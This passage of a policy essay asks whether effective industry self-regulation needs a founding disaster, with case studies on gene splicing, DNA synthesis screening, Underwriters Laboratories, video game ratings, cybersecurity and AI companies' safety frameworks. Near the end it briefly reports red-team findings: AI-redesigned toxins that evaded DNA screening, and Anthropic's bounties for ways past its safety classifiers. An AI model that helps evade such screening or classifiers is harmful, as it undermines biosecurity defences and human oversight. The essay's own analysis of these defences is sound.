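These programmes were generally weak, but the lack of a disaster is only one possible reason. Most were very cheap to join. Government agencies ran many of them, and these agencies wanted long membership lists and had little reason to expel anyone. The programmes also dealt with gradual pollution, which rarely threatens a company's survival. Vidovic and Khanna suggest that a disaster supplies the "stick" these programmes lacked.

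Responsible Care followed the Bhopal disaster, but its early version relied on self-assessment and did not measurably speed up cuts in routine pollution. It had the same flaws as 33/50 and Climate Challenge, which makes poor design a better explanation for those two programmes' weak results than the absence of a disaster.

It is plausible that the design was poor because nothing had frightened the companies, since firms that see no danger to themselves will not vote for inspectors and penalties. The nuclear operators' history before 1979 fits this explanation. But commercial incentives can also persuade firms to accept such measures. The Danish companies accepted verified audits and a real penalty because a tax refund made it worthwhile. The distributors accepted inspection to keep their suppliers, although they are a weaker example because the pressure on them came through Responsible Care,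 and so partly from Bhopal.

These programmes also provide little evidence about preventing catastrophes, because the main evaluations of 33/50, Climate Challenge and Sustainable Slopes did not measure accidents, the one area where Responsible Care did well. Since an accident also hurts the company that causes it, companies might take a voluntary safety scheme more seriously than a voluntary pollution scheme, even if their industry had never had a disaster.

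## Self-regulation that came before a disaster: gene splicing, DNA orders, electrical goods and video games

Geneticists, DNA manufacturers, fire insurers and video game publishers each set up rules before any catastrophe in their own field. People remember these four cases partly because they are unusual, but even one scheme that was both substantive and really self-regulation would refute the claim that effective self-regulation needs a founding disaster.

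### Gene splicing

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, called to warn him that the tumour genes might get into bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment.

By 1973 other researchers had put foreign genes into bacteria. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that gave bacteria new toxins or spliced in DNA from tumour viruses. Many scientists protested, but Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, reports no known breach of this voluntary moratorium.

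In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, and most agreed that gene-splicing work should resume under strict rules. Their main new idea was using bacteria too feeble to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most of this research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments and assigned each of the rest one of four levels of laboratory precautions and one of three grades of weakened bacteria. In the middle grade, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

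No accident had prompted any of this. The scientists feared an epidemic, but they also feared political interference. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers expected a public debate to bring "crippling restrictions". In 1974 the threat of regulation was still a guess, and it became real only after the guidelines existed. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, counts 16 bills on the subject in Congress in 1977, none of which reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

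The moratorium was pure self-regulation, with no inspectors and no penalty except colleagues' disapproval. It was also an easy case, because it lasted seven months, affected few laboratories, and offered little gain to a scientist who broke it unless they published the result, which would reveal the violation. The academics who led it had no competing products on sale, although Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing during the moratorium.

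The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes scientists' compliance with the guidelines to both professional obligation and fear of losing NIH money. Each university's own safety committee did most of the checking, and from 1978 it had to include at least two outsiders.

Cook-Deegan describes two breaches. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria after their laboratory chief spoke to an NIH official, but the public learned of it only in September, from a reporter for *Science*. The investigations ended without a penalty. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He resigned as head of his department and lost several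 grants. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) gives the amount withheld in that case as $162,283.

This system did not bind private companies, and Congress had passed no law to cover them, so NIH opened a voluntary scheme for them in 1980. By 1983, according to Talbot, 51 companies had registered safety committees. Some companies wanted firmer rules. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that academics resented local regulation, while companies and their investors welcomed it because it was predictable.

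Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. This doesn't show that the rules prevented harm, because most experts now think the danger was very small to begin with. Berg and Singer say officials relaxed the rules as evidence of safety accumulated. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, instead says competitive pressure led to the abandonment of most restrictions within a decade, and so calls Asilomar a rhetorical success and a failure in substance. Berg and Singer's explanation is better, because NIH had paid for experiments to test the risks and no harm followed the relaxation.

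Scientists proposed the guidelines, but a government funder enforced them. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) nonetheless treats them as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. Only the moratorium shows a profession restraining itself without a disaster or an enforcer, and it was brief.

### DNA orders

Customers can now send a company a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 researchers in New York State built working poliovirus from its published sequence, which showed that the technology could be misused (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Within a few years, private groups had written software to screen orders. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five Americans, had already made the public worry about biological attack, but synthetic DNA played no part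 in them.

In 2009 leading manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences, have a person examine suspicious matches, and check who the customer is. Competition had nearly led to a weaker standard earlier that year, when two large companies proposed screening with software alone, which was faster and cheaper. They dropped the idea after criticism.

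The consortium covers only about 80 per cent of orders, according to interviews in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. That coverage is much less reassuring against a deliberate attacker than it would be against factory accidents. Each plant that joins a safety scheme removes some of the danger, but an attacker can try one supplier after another until one fills the order. The share of *companies* that screen therefore matters more than the share of orders. Writing for the funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a goal of more than 80 per cent of companies by 2030, and they also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

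In an early test of that kind, released in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The sales were legal and the buyers were harmless, but a company that screened well should have asked questions. In another test, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins so that they no longer resembled the originals, and screening software often missed them. The software's makers then worked with Microsoft on a fix, and by 2025 the improved tools caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

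Government rules followed slowly, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* traces them from advisory guidance in 2010 to a 2024 framework for buyers with federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the stricter policy with which the White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal money for life sciences may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more, using tools verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST will also stage mock attacks on suppliers, whereas the earlier system relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October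 2027.

A supplier outside the consortium that sells only to private customers can still ignore all of this. According to Esvelt, whose comments Wang (2026) reports in the Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, an attacker could also order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them together. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and NTI notes that major American manufacturers have endorsed such legislation. Their reason is free riding, since a company that screens pays for the work and turns away some business while a careless rival does neither.

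On the four tests, the consortium has a common standard, but its members mostly vouch for their own compliance. Its heaviest penalty is loss of membership, and a company can go on selling without it. The 2024 test also suggests that most suppliers were still easy to deceive, despite any earlier improvement. The companies did act on a forecast of harm, before a disaster, as AI developers later did with their safety frameworks. This shows that companies can act in time, but not that self-regulation can be *effective* without a disaster.

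### Electrical goods

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago had a huge display of electric lighting, and worried fire insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, to examine the wiring. Merrill saw that nobody was systematically testing the new products. In 1894 he opened a small laboratory with the insurers' money, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

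UL's method has changed little. Its engineers write a standard for a type of product and test a manufacturer's samples against it. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on the product. Inspectors then make unannounced visits to the factory to check that the goods on the production line match the samples. A manufacturer that fails an inspection can lose the mark. No general federal law requires the mark on household appliances, but many local codes require tested equipment, and large retailers are reluctant to stock goods without the mark.

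No single electrical disaster had led to this. The fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, which killed about 600 people after a stage light set a curtain alight, came in 1903, when UL was already well established. But the great fires of Chicago in 1871 and Boston in 1872, neither of them electrical, had bankrupted dozens of fire insurers. Insurers therefore knew, before any major electrical disaster, how much one careless property owner could cost them.

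Many small fires could create much of the same pressure for safety testing as one disaster, because insurers bore their combined cost. Suppose a badly designed lamp socket starts a fire each year in one of every 10,000 buildings that use it. A shopkeeper with the socket will probably never have a fire, and its manufacturer may never hear of one. An insurer covering 200,000 such buildings pays for about 20 fires a year. If each costs $5,000, the insurer loses $100,000 a year and has good reason to spend $20,000 on testing sockets. The manufacturer has a reason to cooperate once customers with untested sockets pay more for insurance.

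This mechanism works only when losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to insure. It gives little guidance about an accident that has never happened, and private insurers cannot cover one that would ruin them. Congress addressed the second problem for nuclear reactors in the Price-Anderson Act.

UL meets the criteria for standards, inspection and penalties, though not perfectly. Manufacturers' fees soon replaced the insurers' subsidy, so UL now depends on the companies it judges. Companies can also cheat on its tests. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric, a large maker of circuit breakers, disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval for many products by deception. By then its breakers were in a great many American homes. UL probably improved safety, but the effect is hard to measure because building codes, firefighting and wiring all improved over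 the same decades.

The more serious doubt is whether UL counts as self-regulation, since insurers started it to control other people's products, much as clothing brands later used the Bangladesh Accord to control their suppliers. UL is strong evidence that private regulation can work without a founding disaster, but weaker evidence that manufacturers would have created it themselves.

### Video game ratings

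In the early 1990s American publishers had no common system for telling parents what a video game contained. Restraint was hard because a company that toned down a game could lose sales to a rival that didn't. This happened with *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which players could tear out a defeated opponent's heart. When it came out for home consoles in 1993, Nintendo insisted on a version without blood. Sega allowed the blood but put its own age label on the game, and its version sold better. After that, Nintendo let the sequel keep the blood.

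In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games. Two months later Lieberman introduced a bill for a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry did not produce an adequate system within about a year. The publishers formed a trade association. Their new Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) began work in September 1994, and the bill went no further.

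A publisher must show the board a game's most extreme content, and raters with no ties to the industry choose an age category. No law requires a rating, but console makers refuse to license unrated games and most large shops refuse to stock them. The board can also fine publishers. In 2005 it found that *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* contained a hidden sex scene that its publisher had not disclosed. The board changed the game's rating to adults only, and major retailers removed it from their shelves.

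The Federal Trade Commission also measured the improvement by sending unaccompanied teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over. The share who succeeded fell from 85 per cent in 2000 to 13 per cent in 2010. That year, 38 per cent could buy a film on DVD with a comparable rating and 64 per cent could buy a music CD with a warning label, so the improvement for games was not simply a general change in how shops treated teenagers. Much of the credit belongs to retailers, who checked buyers' ages.

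The ESRB passes all four tests, and no disaster came before it. It is the clearest counterexample here to the claim that a founding disaster is necessary, but it required unusually little of its members. Publishers could keep making violent games as long as they labelled them, and the harm the ratings address is disputed.

### When is it cheaper to act first?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, offer a model that fits the publishers well. Supporters of a law must spend money and effort to inform themselves, organise and lobby. An industry can therefore avoid a law by voluntarily doing just enough that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies that money and effort.

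Suppose an industry could take eight safety measures, each worth $10 million to the public and costing the industry $6 million. A law would require all eight, and a successful campaign for it would cost the public $30 million. If the industry does nothing, campaigning is worthwhile because the public would spend $30 million to gain $80 million. If the industry adopts five measures, a law would add only the other three, worth $30 million, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The public then has no reason to campaign, and the industry spends $30 million instead of the $48 million that the law would have cost it.

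The public is no worse off in this example. It gets $50 million of safety without a campaign, and the law's $80 million of safety would also come to $50 million after subtracting the $30 million cost of a campaign. But the result depends on how much the campaign would cost.

| Cost of a campaign | Measures the industry adopts | Cost to the industry | Saving compared with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
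| $80 million or more | None | None | No law is likely |
| $50 million | 3 | $18 million | $30 million |
| $30 million | 5 | $30 million | $18 million |
| $10 million | 7 | $42 million | $6 million |

In the model, a disaster helps but is not essential. It makes campaigning easier because voters are already angry and legislators are already listening. In the table, it might move an industry from three measures to seven. But two determined senators can have the same effect without a disaster.

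Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how easily the public could organise. Releases fell more where membership grew. This supports the model, but places where more people join such groups may also differ in other ways, such as having customers who prefer clean companies.

The threat of a law can lead an industry to regulate itself even if the law would not survive in court. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors because it violated free speech, and noted how well the industry's own system worked. The courts might also have struck down a federal rating commission, but publishers could not be sure of that in 1994.

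The model also implies that an industry has a reason to do as little as will satisfy its critics, who may be easy to satisfy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned of voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict laws, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. A threat of law can therefore produce symbolic self-regulation as easily as substantive self-regulation, unless the people making the threat know what to ask for. Lieberman knew what to ask for in 1994 and could easily see whether he had got it, but an outsider would find it harder to judge an inspection of a chemical plant or a DNA supplier than a label on a box.

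The example also treats the industry as one firm. Separate firms would still be tempted to leave the five measures to their rivals. Console makers and shops solved this problem for video game publishers by refusing unrated games.

### What took the place of a disaster

Shared belief in a danger was enough to start two of the schemes. Geneticists kept to their moratorium for seven months because of it, and DNA manufacturers came together, though their screening remained unreliable. In both cases the lasting penalties came from funders, first the NIH and now federal funders more generally. For electrical goods, insurers imposed the penalties. For video games, the threat came from legislators, and shops and console makers then penalized rule-breaking.

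A founding disaster is therefore not always necessary, since the ESRB had none and UL at least had no electrical one. But their dangers were easier to self-regulate. Electrical fires were common enough for insurers to price, and anyone could read a rating. The DNA manufacturers faced the danger most like a catastrophe, one that is rare, hard to see and possibly enormous, and their scheme did worst in testing. Seventeen years after founding their consortium, the companies are asking governments for the enforcement they could not supply themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that the industry now supports legal requirements, and that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening rules.

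## Cybersecurity: repeated major incidents and no equivalent of INPO

The video game publishers showed that an industry can regulate itself without first having a disaster. Cybersecurity tests whether a disaster is *sufficient* to produce serious self-regulation. The table lists four incidents that might have led the industries involved to found a strong self-regulatory body.

| Incident | What happened | Estimated loss |
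|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread to companies worldwide | About $10 billion |
| SolarWinds, discovered December 2020 | Russian spies hid a back door in updates to network-management software, which about 18,000 customers installed | About $90 million in insured losses; no reliable total |
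| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Criminals locked the company's business computers, and it shut its fuel pipeline for five days | $4.4 million ransom; no reliable total |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion at large American companies |

These estimates measure different things. The NotPetya figure is the White House's estimate of worldwide damage, while the CrowdStrike figure, from the insurer Parametrix, covers only direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Nobody has credibly estimated the value of the information spies obtained through the SolarWinds breach, which gave them access to at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

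NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, at least, were financial disasters. NotPetya cost several times as much as the clean-up at Three Mile Island. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown also caused panic buying that emptied filling stations, because the pipeline normally carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. None of the industries involved responded by founding a body that inspects its members and penalises careless ones. Someone who thinks a disaster is sufficient to produce effective self-regulation could argue that these incidents were not bad enough, but would need a threshold, set in advance, that Three Mile Island passes and NotPetya does not.

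### Sharing warnings and reporting attacks

American companies began to share warnings about attacks long before these incidents. In 1998 President Clinton, acting on a commission's forecast that the danger would grow, asked each vital industry to set up an information-sharing and analysis centre. Banks opened the first in 1999. Members report suspicious activity to their centre, which sends warnings and advice to the others.

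The centres help companies that already want to protect themselves, but generally have no binding standards, inspections or penalties. Because companies choose whether to join, it is also hard to show that the centres improve security.

Even this modest cooperation depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share warnings. In early November, three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew the law before it expired in December (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

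Congress also passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to concerns that arose after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, observed that four years after the law passed there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

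Government moved faster on pipelines. The Transportation Security Administration's guidelines had been voluntary, but within weeks of the Colonial shutdown it ordered pipeline companies to report attacks, and it soon required specific protections. As with offshore drilling, the crisis led mainly to government rules.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Days after the Colonial shutdown began, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts loosely based on the agency that investigates plane crashes. The order required the board to look at SolarWinds first. Instead, it began in 2022 with a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used free software, and then studied a hacking group called Lapsus$.

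The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review had the clearest effect. In 2023 Chinese hackers had read the email of senior American officials, and the board concluded that avoidable errors by Microsoft had let them in. Microsoft's chief executive then told staff to put security ahead of other priorities. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) credits the board with this change, though Greene helped to create the board and later served on it. Microsoft had announced a security programme before the report came out, and an instruction to staff does not show that security improved. Still, the case suggests that public criticism from an expert body can influence a very large company.

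The board could not inspect companies before an incident, compel them to give evidence, or punish them. Candour was also a problem. Greene recalls that companies under attack feared CISA would pass on to the board what they had told the agency in confidence.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. The stated reason, in a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, was "eliminating the misuse of resources". A leading House Republican objected that the board had no safeguard against members' conflicts of interest. Biden's order remains in force, but the board has no members.

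The board's absence stood out in November 2026, when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had outages within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that each organisation had largely been left to investigate itself. However, even a fully staffed board might not have reviewed these outages, as none of its completed reviews concerned an accidental outage.

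Members of Congress have proposed two replacements. Senator Ed Markey's September bill would create a board that would also investigate oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, 2026). A second bill followed during the November outages (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Both will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Either would create government investigators rather than a self-regulator.

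### The payment card standard

The payment card industry has a much stronger private scheme. Its Data Security Standard sets rules for protecting card details that apply to every business handling them. Visa released the first version in 2004, according to Verizon's *the history of pci compliance*. The PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard, began in 2006, jointly owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa.

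Between those dates, in 2005, the payment processor CardSystems disclosed that intruders had gained access to about 40 million card accounts. Visa and American Express decided to stop using the company. The breach may have hastened the council's creation, but the standard already existed. Card fraud, like electrical fires, happened often enough that preventing it was worth the money.

Card companies impose the standard on shops through a chain of contracts. They make rules for the banks that process payments, and those banks require the shops they serve to follow the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) leaves fines to the card companies, which do not publish a scale. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry reports of fines from $5,000 to $100,000 a month. A shop can also lose the right to accept cards, as Manatt's *PCI DSS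 and Card Brands* warns, and few could survive that.

The fines hurt small businesses most. A shop with yearly sales of $1 million would lose 6 per cent of its revenue to fines of $5,000 a month, while a company the size of Meta would lose less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to fines of $100,000 a month.

Most businesses get the weakest form of inspection. An outside assessor must visit every business with more than six million card transactions a year, and some with between one and six million. Smaller businesses fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pay an approved company to scan their systems remotely every quarter.

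Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested those scans. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan could in principle detect, and bought six scanning services costing $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. The researchers then ran a simpler scan on 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

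These results cast serious doubt on the certificates that small shops rely on, but they do not cover on-site audits. Audits do not guarantee security either. In 2013 the retailer Target lost data on 40 million cards although it had been certified as compliant.

Full compliance is also uncommon. Park and Hastings cite Verizon figures showing that it fell from 43.4 per cent of organisations in 2020 to 32.4 per cent in 2022 and 14.3 per cent in 2023, though the last drop may reflect preparations for a new version of the standard. They blame weak enforcement, especially the reliance on banks to enforce the standard, since banks may be lenient with shops for fear of losing them as customers.

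That explanation is plausible, but the comparison they offer to support it is poor. They infer from the small number of organisations penalised that 92 per cent comply with America's health-privacy law. By that method, a regulator that never punished anyone would score 100 per cent. Their figure of 70 per cent for a European security law is the share of governments expected to have adopted it, not the share of companies that obey it.

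The card scheme has binding standards and credible penalties, but only larger businesses face real outside inspection. Evidence of improvement is mixed. Park and Hastings cite research finding that the standard reduces fraud, which it could do even if few businesses follow every requirement.

The card companies had a clearer success when they changed who paid for fraud. From October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards used in American shops generally fell on whichever side, the shop's or the card issuer's, had not adopted chip technology. This gave shops a reason to buy chip readers without an inspector telling them to. Visa reported that by 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had installed them. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent.

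### Proposals for a cybersecurity INPO

In *Cybersecurity and the North American Electric Grid* (2014), a former director of the CIA (Hayden), a former chairman of the federal energy regulator (Hébert) and a former energy official (Tierney) proposed a direct copy of INPO for the electricity industry. They argued that compulsory standards change too slowly to keep up with attackers and can discourage extra effort. A utility that checked itself more strictly than the rules required would find more of its own violations and might face more penalties.

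The proposed institute would have evaluated individual facilities, analysed attacks and trained staff. To attract members, Congress would have protected utilities with good evaluations from some lawsuits, and the government would have backed their insurance. According to the report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, utilities would otherwise invest too little in cybersecurity because some of the benefit goes to other companies.

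The report urged the industry to act before a major attack forced it to. It also acknowledged that the number of companies was an obstacle INPO had not faced. About 3,200 utilities distribute electricity to American customers.

The American electricity industry did not found the proposed institute, even after hackers showed the danger by cutting off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Utilities continued to rely on NERC's compulsory standards, their information-sharing centre and voluntary peer reviews among transmission companies.

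A later proposal for water utilities resembles NERC more than INPO. Two U.S. congressmen introduced *H.R. 7922* (2024) to create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. StateScoop's *New cybersecurity bill would shore up water system protections* describes it as a non-federal body of water and cybersecurity experts that would write and enforce rules, working with the Environmental Protection Agency. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Its sponsor tried again with *H.R. 2594* (2025), which went to two House committees and will also lapse unless it becomes law by 3 January 2027.

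The American Water Works Association strongly supported the second bill (AWWA, 2025). Two years earlier, it had joined a legal challenge to the EPA's attempt to add cybersecurity to routine inspections of water systems, and the EPA withdrew the plan. The association's support for the bill is therefore consistent with wanting to write the rules before a regulator does.

### Why no strong body emerged

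A company that has been attacked can present itself as a victim. Russia carried out NotPetya and the SolarWinds intrusion, and criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline. Having an attacker to blame may well have reduced the pressure on those companies, but it cannot explain why makers of security software did not found an inspectorate after the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no attacker.

More important, the companies at fault often bear little of the loss. NotPetya entered through a small Ukrainian software maker but did enormous damage to the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the losses from its faulty update. Colonial is the exception, because criminals got in through its own poorly protected account and its own pipeline stopped. But an industry can still act when outsiders bear the harm, as chemical companies did after Bhopal.

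Weak legal liability widens that gap. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Covino predicted in an article for CEPA that CrowdStrike would probably avoid legal consequences while Delta faced investigations and lawsuits over its cancelled flights. That prediction may prove wrong, because in May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of Delta's claim against CrowdStrike go ahead. Limited liability is also only a partial explanation, since reactor owners had it too.

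The losses were also spread over many companies in different industries, which had no common association and little reason to form one. But some losses were large enough to justify major effort. After NotPetya, Merck went to court to recover $1.4 billion from its insurers, a more direct remedy than trying to reform the software industry.

The number and variety of companies make self-regulation difficult for electricity distributors, and more so for America's roughly 50,000 local water systems. Yet the card standard reaches millions of businesses because they all need a bank to process their payments. Large numbers do make thorough inspection expensive, which helps explain the reliance on questionnaires and cheap scans. But they do not explain why there is no equivalent of INPO in CrowdStrike's part of the industry, where a handful of companies have most of the market.

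None of the industries involved in the four incidents had to fear for its survival, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. Businesses can change software suppliers but cannot give up software, and the East Coast could not quickly do without its main fuel pipeline. This difference matters more than the number of deaths, because none of the four incidents is known to have killed many people, and Three Mile Island did not either.

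CrowdStrike kept about 97 per cent of its existing subscription revenue in the months after the outage. Shares in its rival SentinelOne rose about 8 per cent on the day of the outage. One day's trading in one company is weak evidence, but the rise is the opposite of what Barnett and King found among chemical firms after Bhopal. A company that expects to gain customers from a rival's failure has little reason to pay for an institute to prevent it. This explanation fits the four incidents better than the others do, though weak liability probably reduced the incentive further.

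### What sector bodies and insurers have achieved

Narrower arrangements have solved some cybersecurity problems, so it may be unfair to judge the whole field by its lack of an INPO. In 2015, American banks founded Sheltered Harbor in response to exercises that simulated attacks on the financial system, rather than to a real disaster. Its members store a protected copy of customers' account data every night, so that people could still reach their money if an attack disabled their bank. No major attack has yet tested the system.

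After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft required antivirus companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. A fault should then reach a small number of computers before it can crash millions. Microsoft imposed this rule on companies that depend on it, much as console makers had done in video games, so it is only partly self-regulation, but it directly addresses the cause of the outage.

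Insurers have also changed companies' behaviour. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised their prices and began to refuse customers who lacked basic protections, such as a second login step. This requirement was useful, since the Colonial attackers had used an old account that needed only a password.

However, their checks are often superficial. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had wrongly stated that it used a second login step, which Travelers learned only after an attack. Insurers have also limited their exposure to the largest losses, which gives them much less reason to make customers prevent those losses. Merck's insurers refused to pay for the NotPetya attack, arguing that it was an act of war. Merck won in the lower courts and then settled, but since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies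 to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

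## AI safety frameworks: acting on a forecast catastrophe

The leading AI companies began writing safety rules for themselves before any catastrophe had happened, because they expected one. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing committed them to nothing, but it put on record that the heads of competing firms feared the same disaster. The geneticists who postponed experiments before the Asilomar conference had also acted on a forecast, but they were not selling competing products.

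### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies said they would keep these promises until laws covered the same issues, but they accepted no penalties for breaking them. Nine more companies joined later.

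In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average score was about half of the available points overall and 17 per cent for protecting model weights. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would also score badly, so these figures are better evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

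At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Each company chose its own level, as in Responsible Care.

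Most of the large American developers met the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and issued it in August. Some signatories, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had published nothing by the Paris summit.

### How a framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

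Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model reaches the capability threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it against an earlier wording of this threshold. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, and it also answered sets of technical questions. In one trial, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model had done so.

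That was enough to trigger a set of safeguards called ASL-3. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, now read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted researchers can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers and has tightened security against theft of the model's weights.

Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, made the decision. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. No rival, regulator or outside inspector could overrule them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left such decisions to their own executives, with advice from internal committees.

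### The frameworks and the four tests

The frameworks set standards, but each company writes its own framework and can revise it. The main complaint in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is that self-regulation is unstable while developers can change their commitments at will.

Inspection has been weak but is improving at one company. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic appoints them, and it said in February that its models did not yet require such a review. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. The evaluators had started work by the end of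 November. This arrangement resembles an INPO team watching a control room more closely than anything in the original frameworks did.

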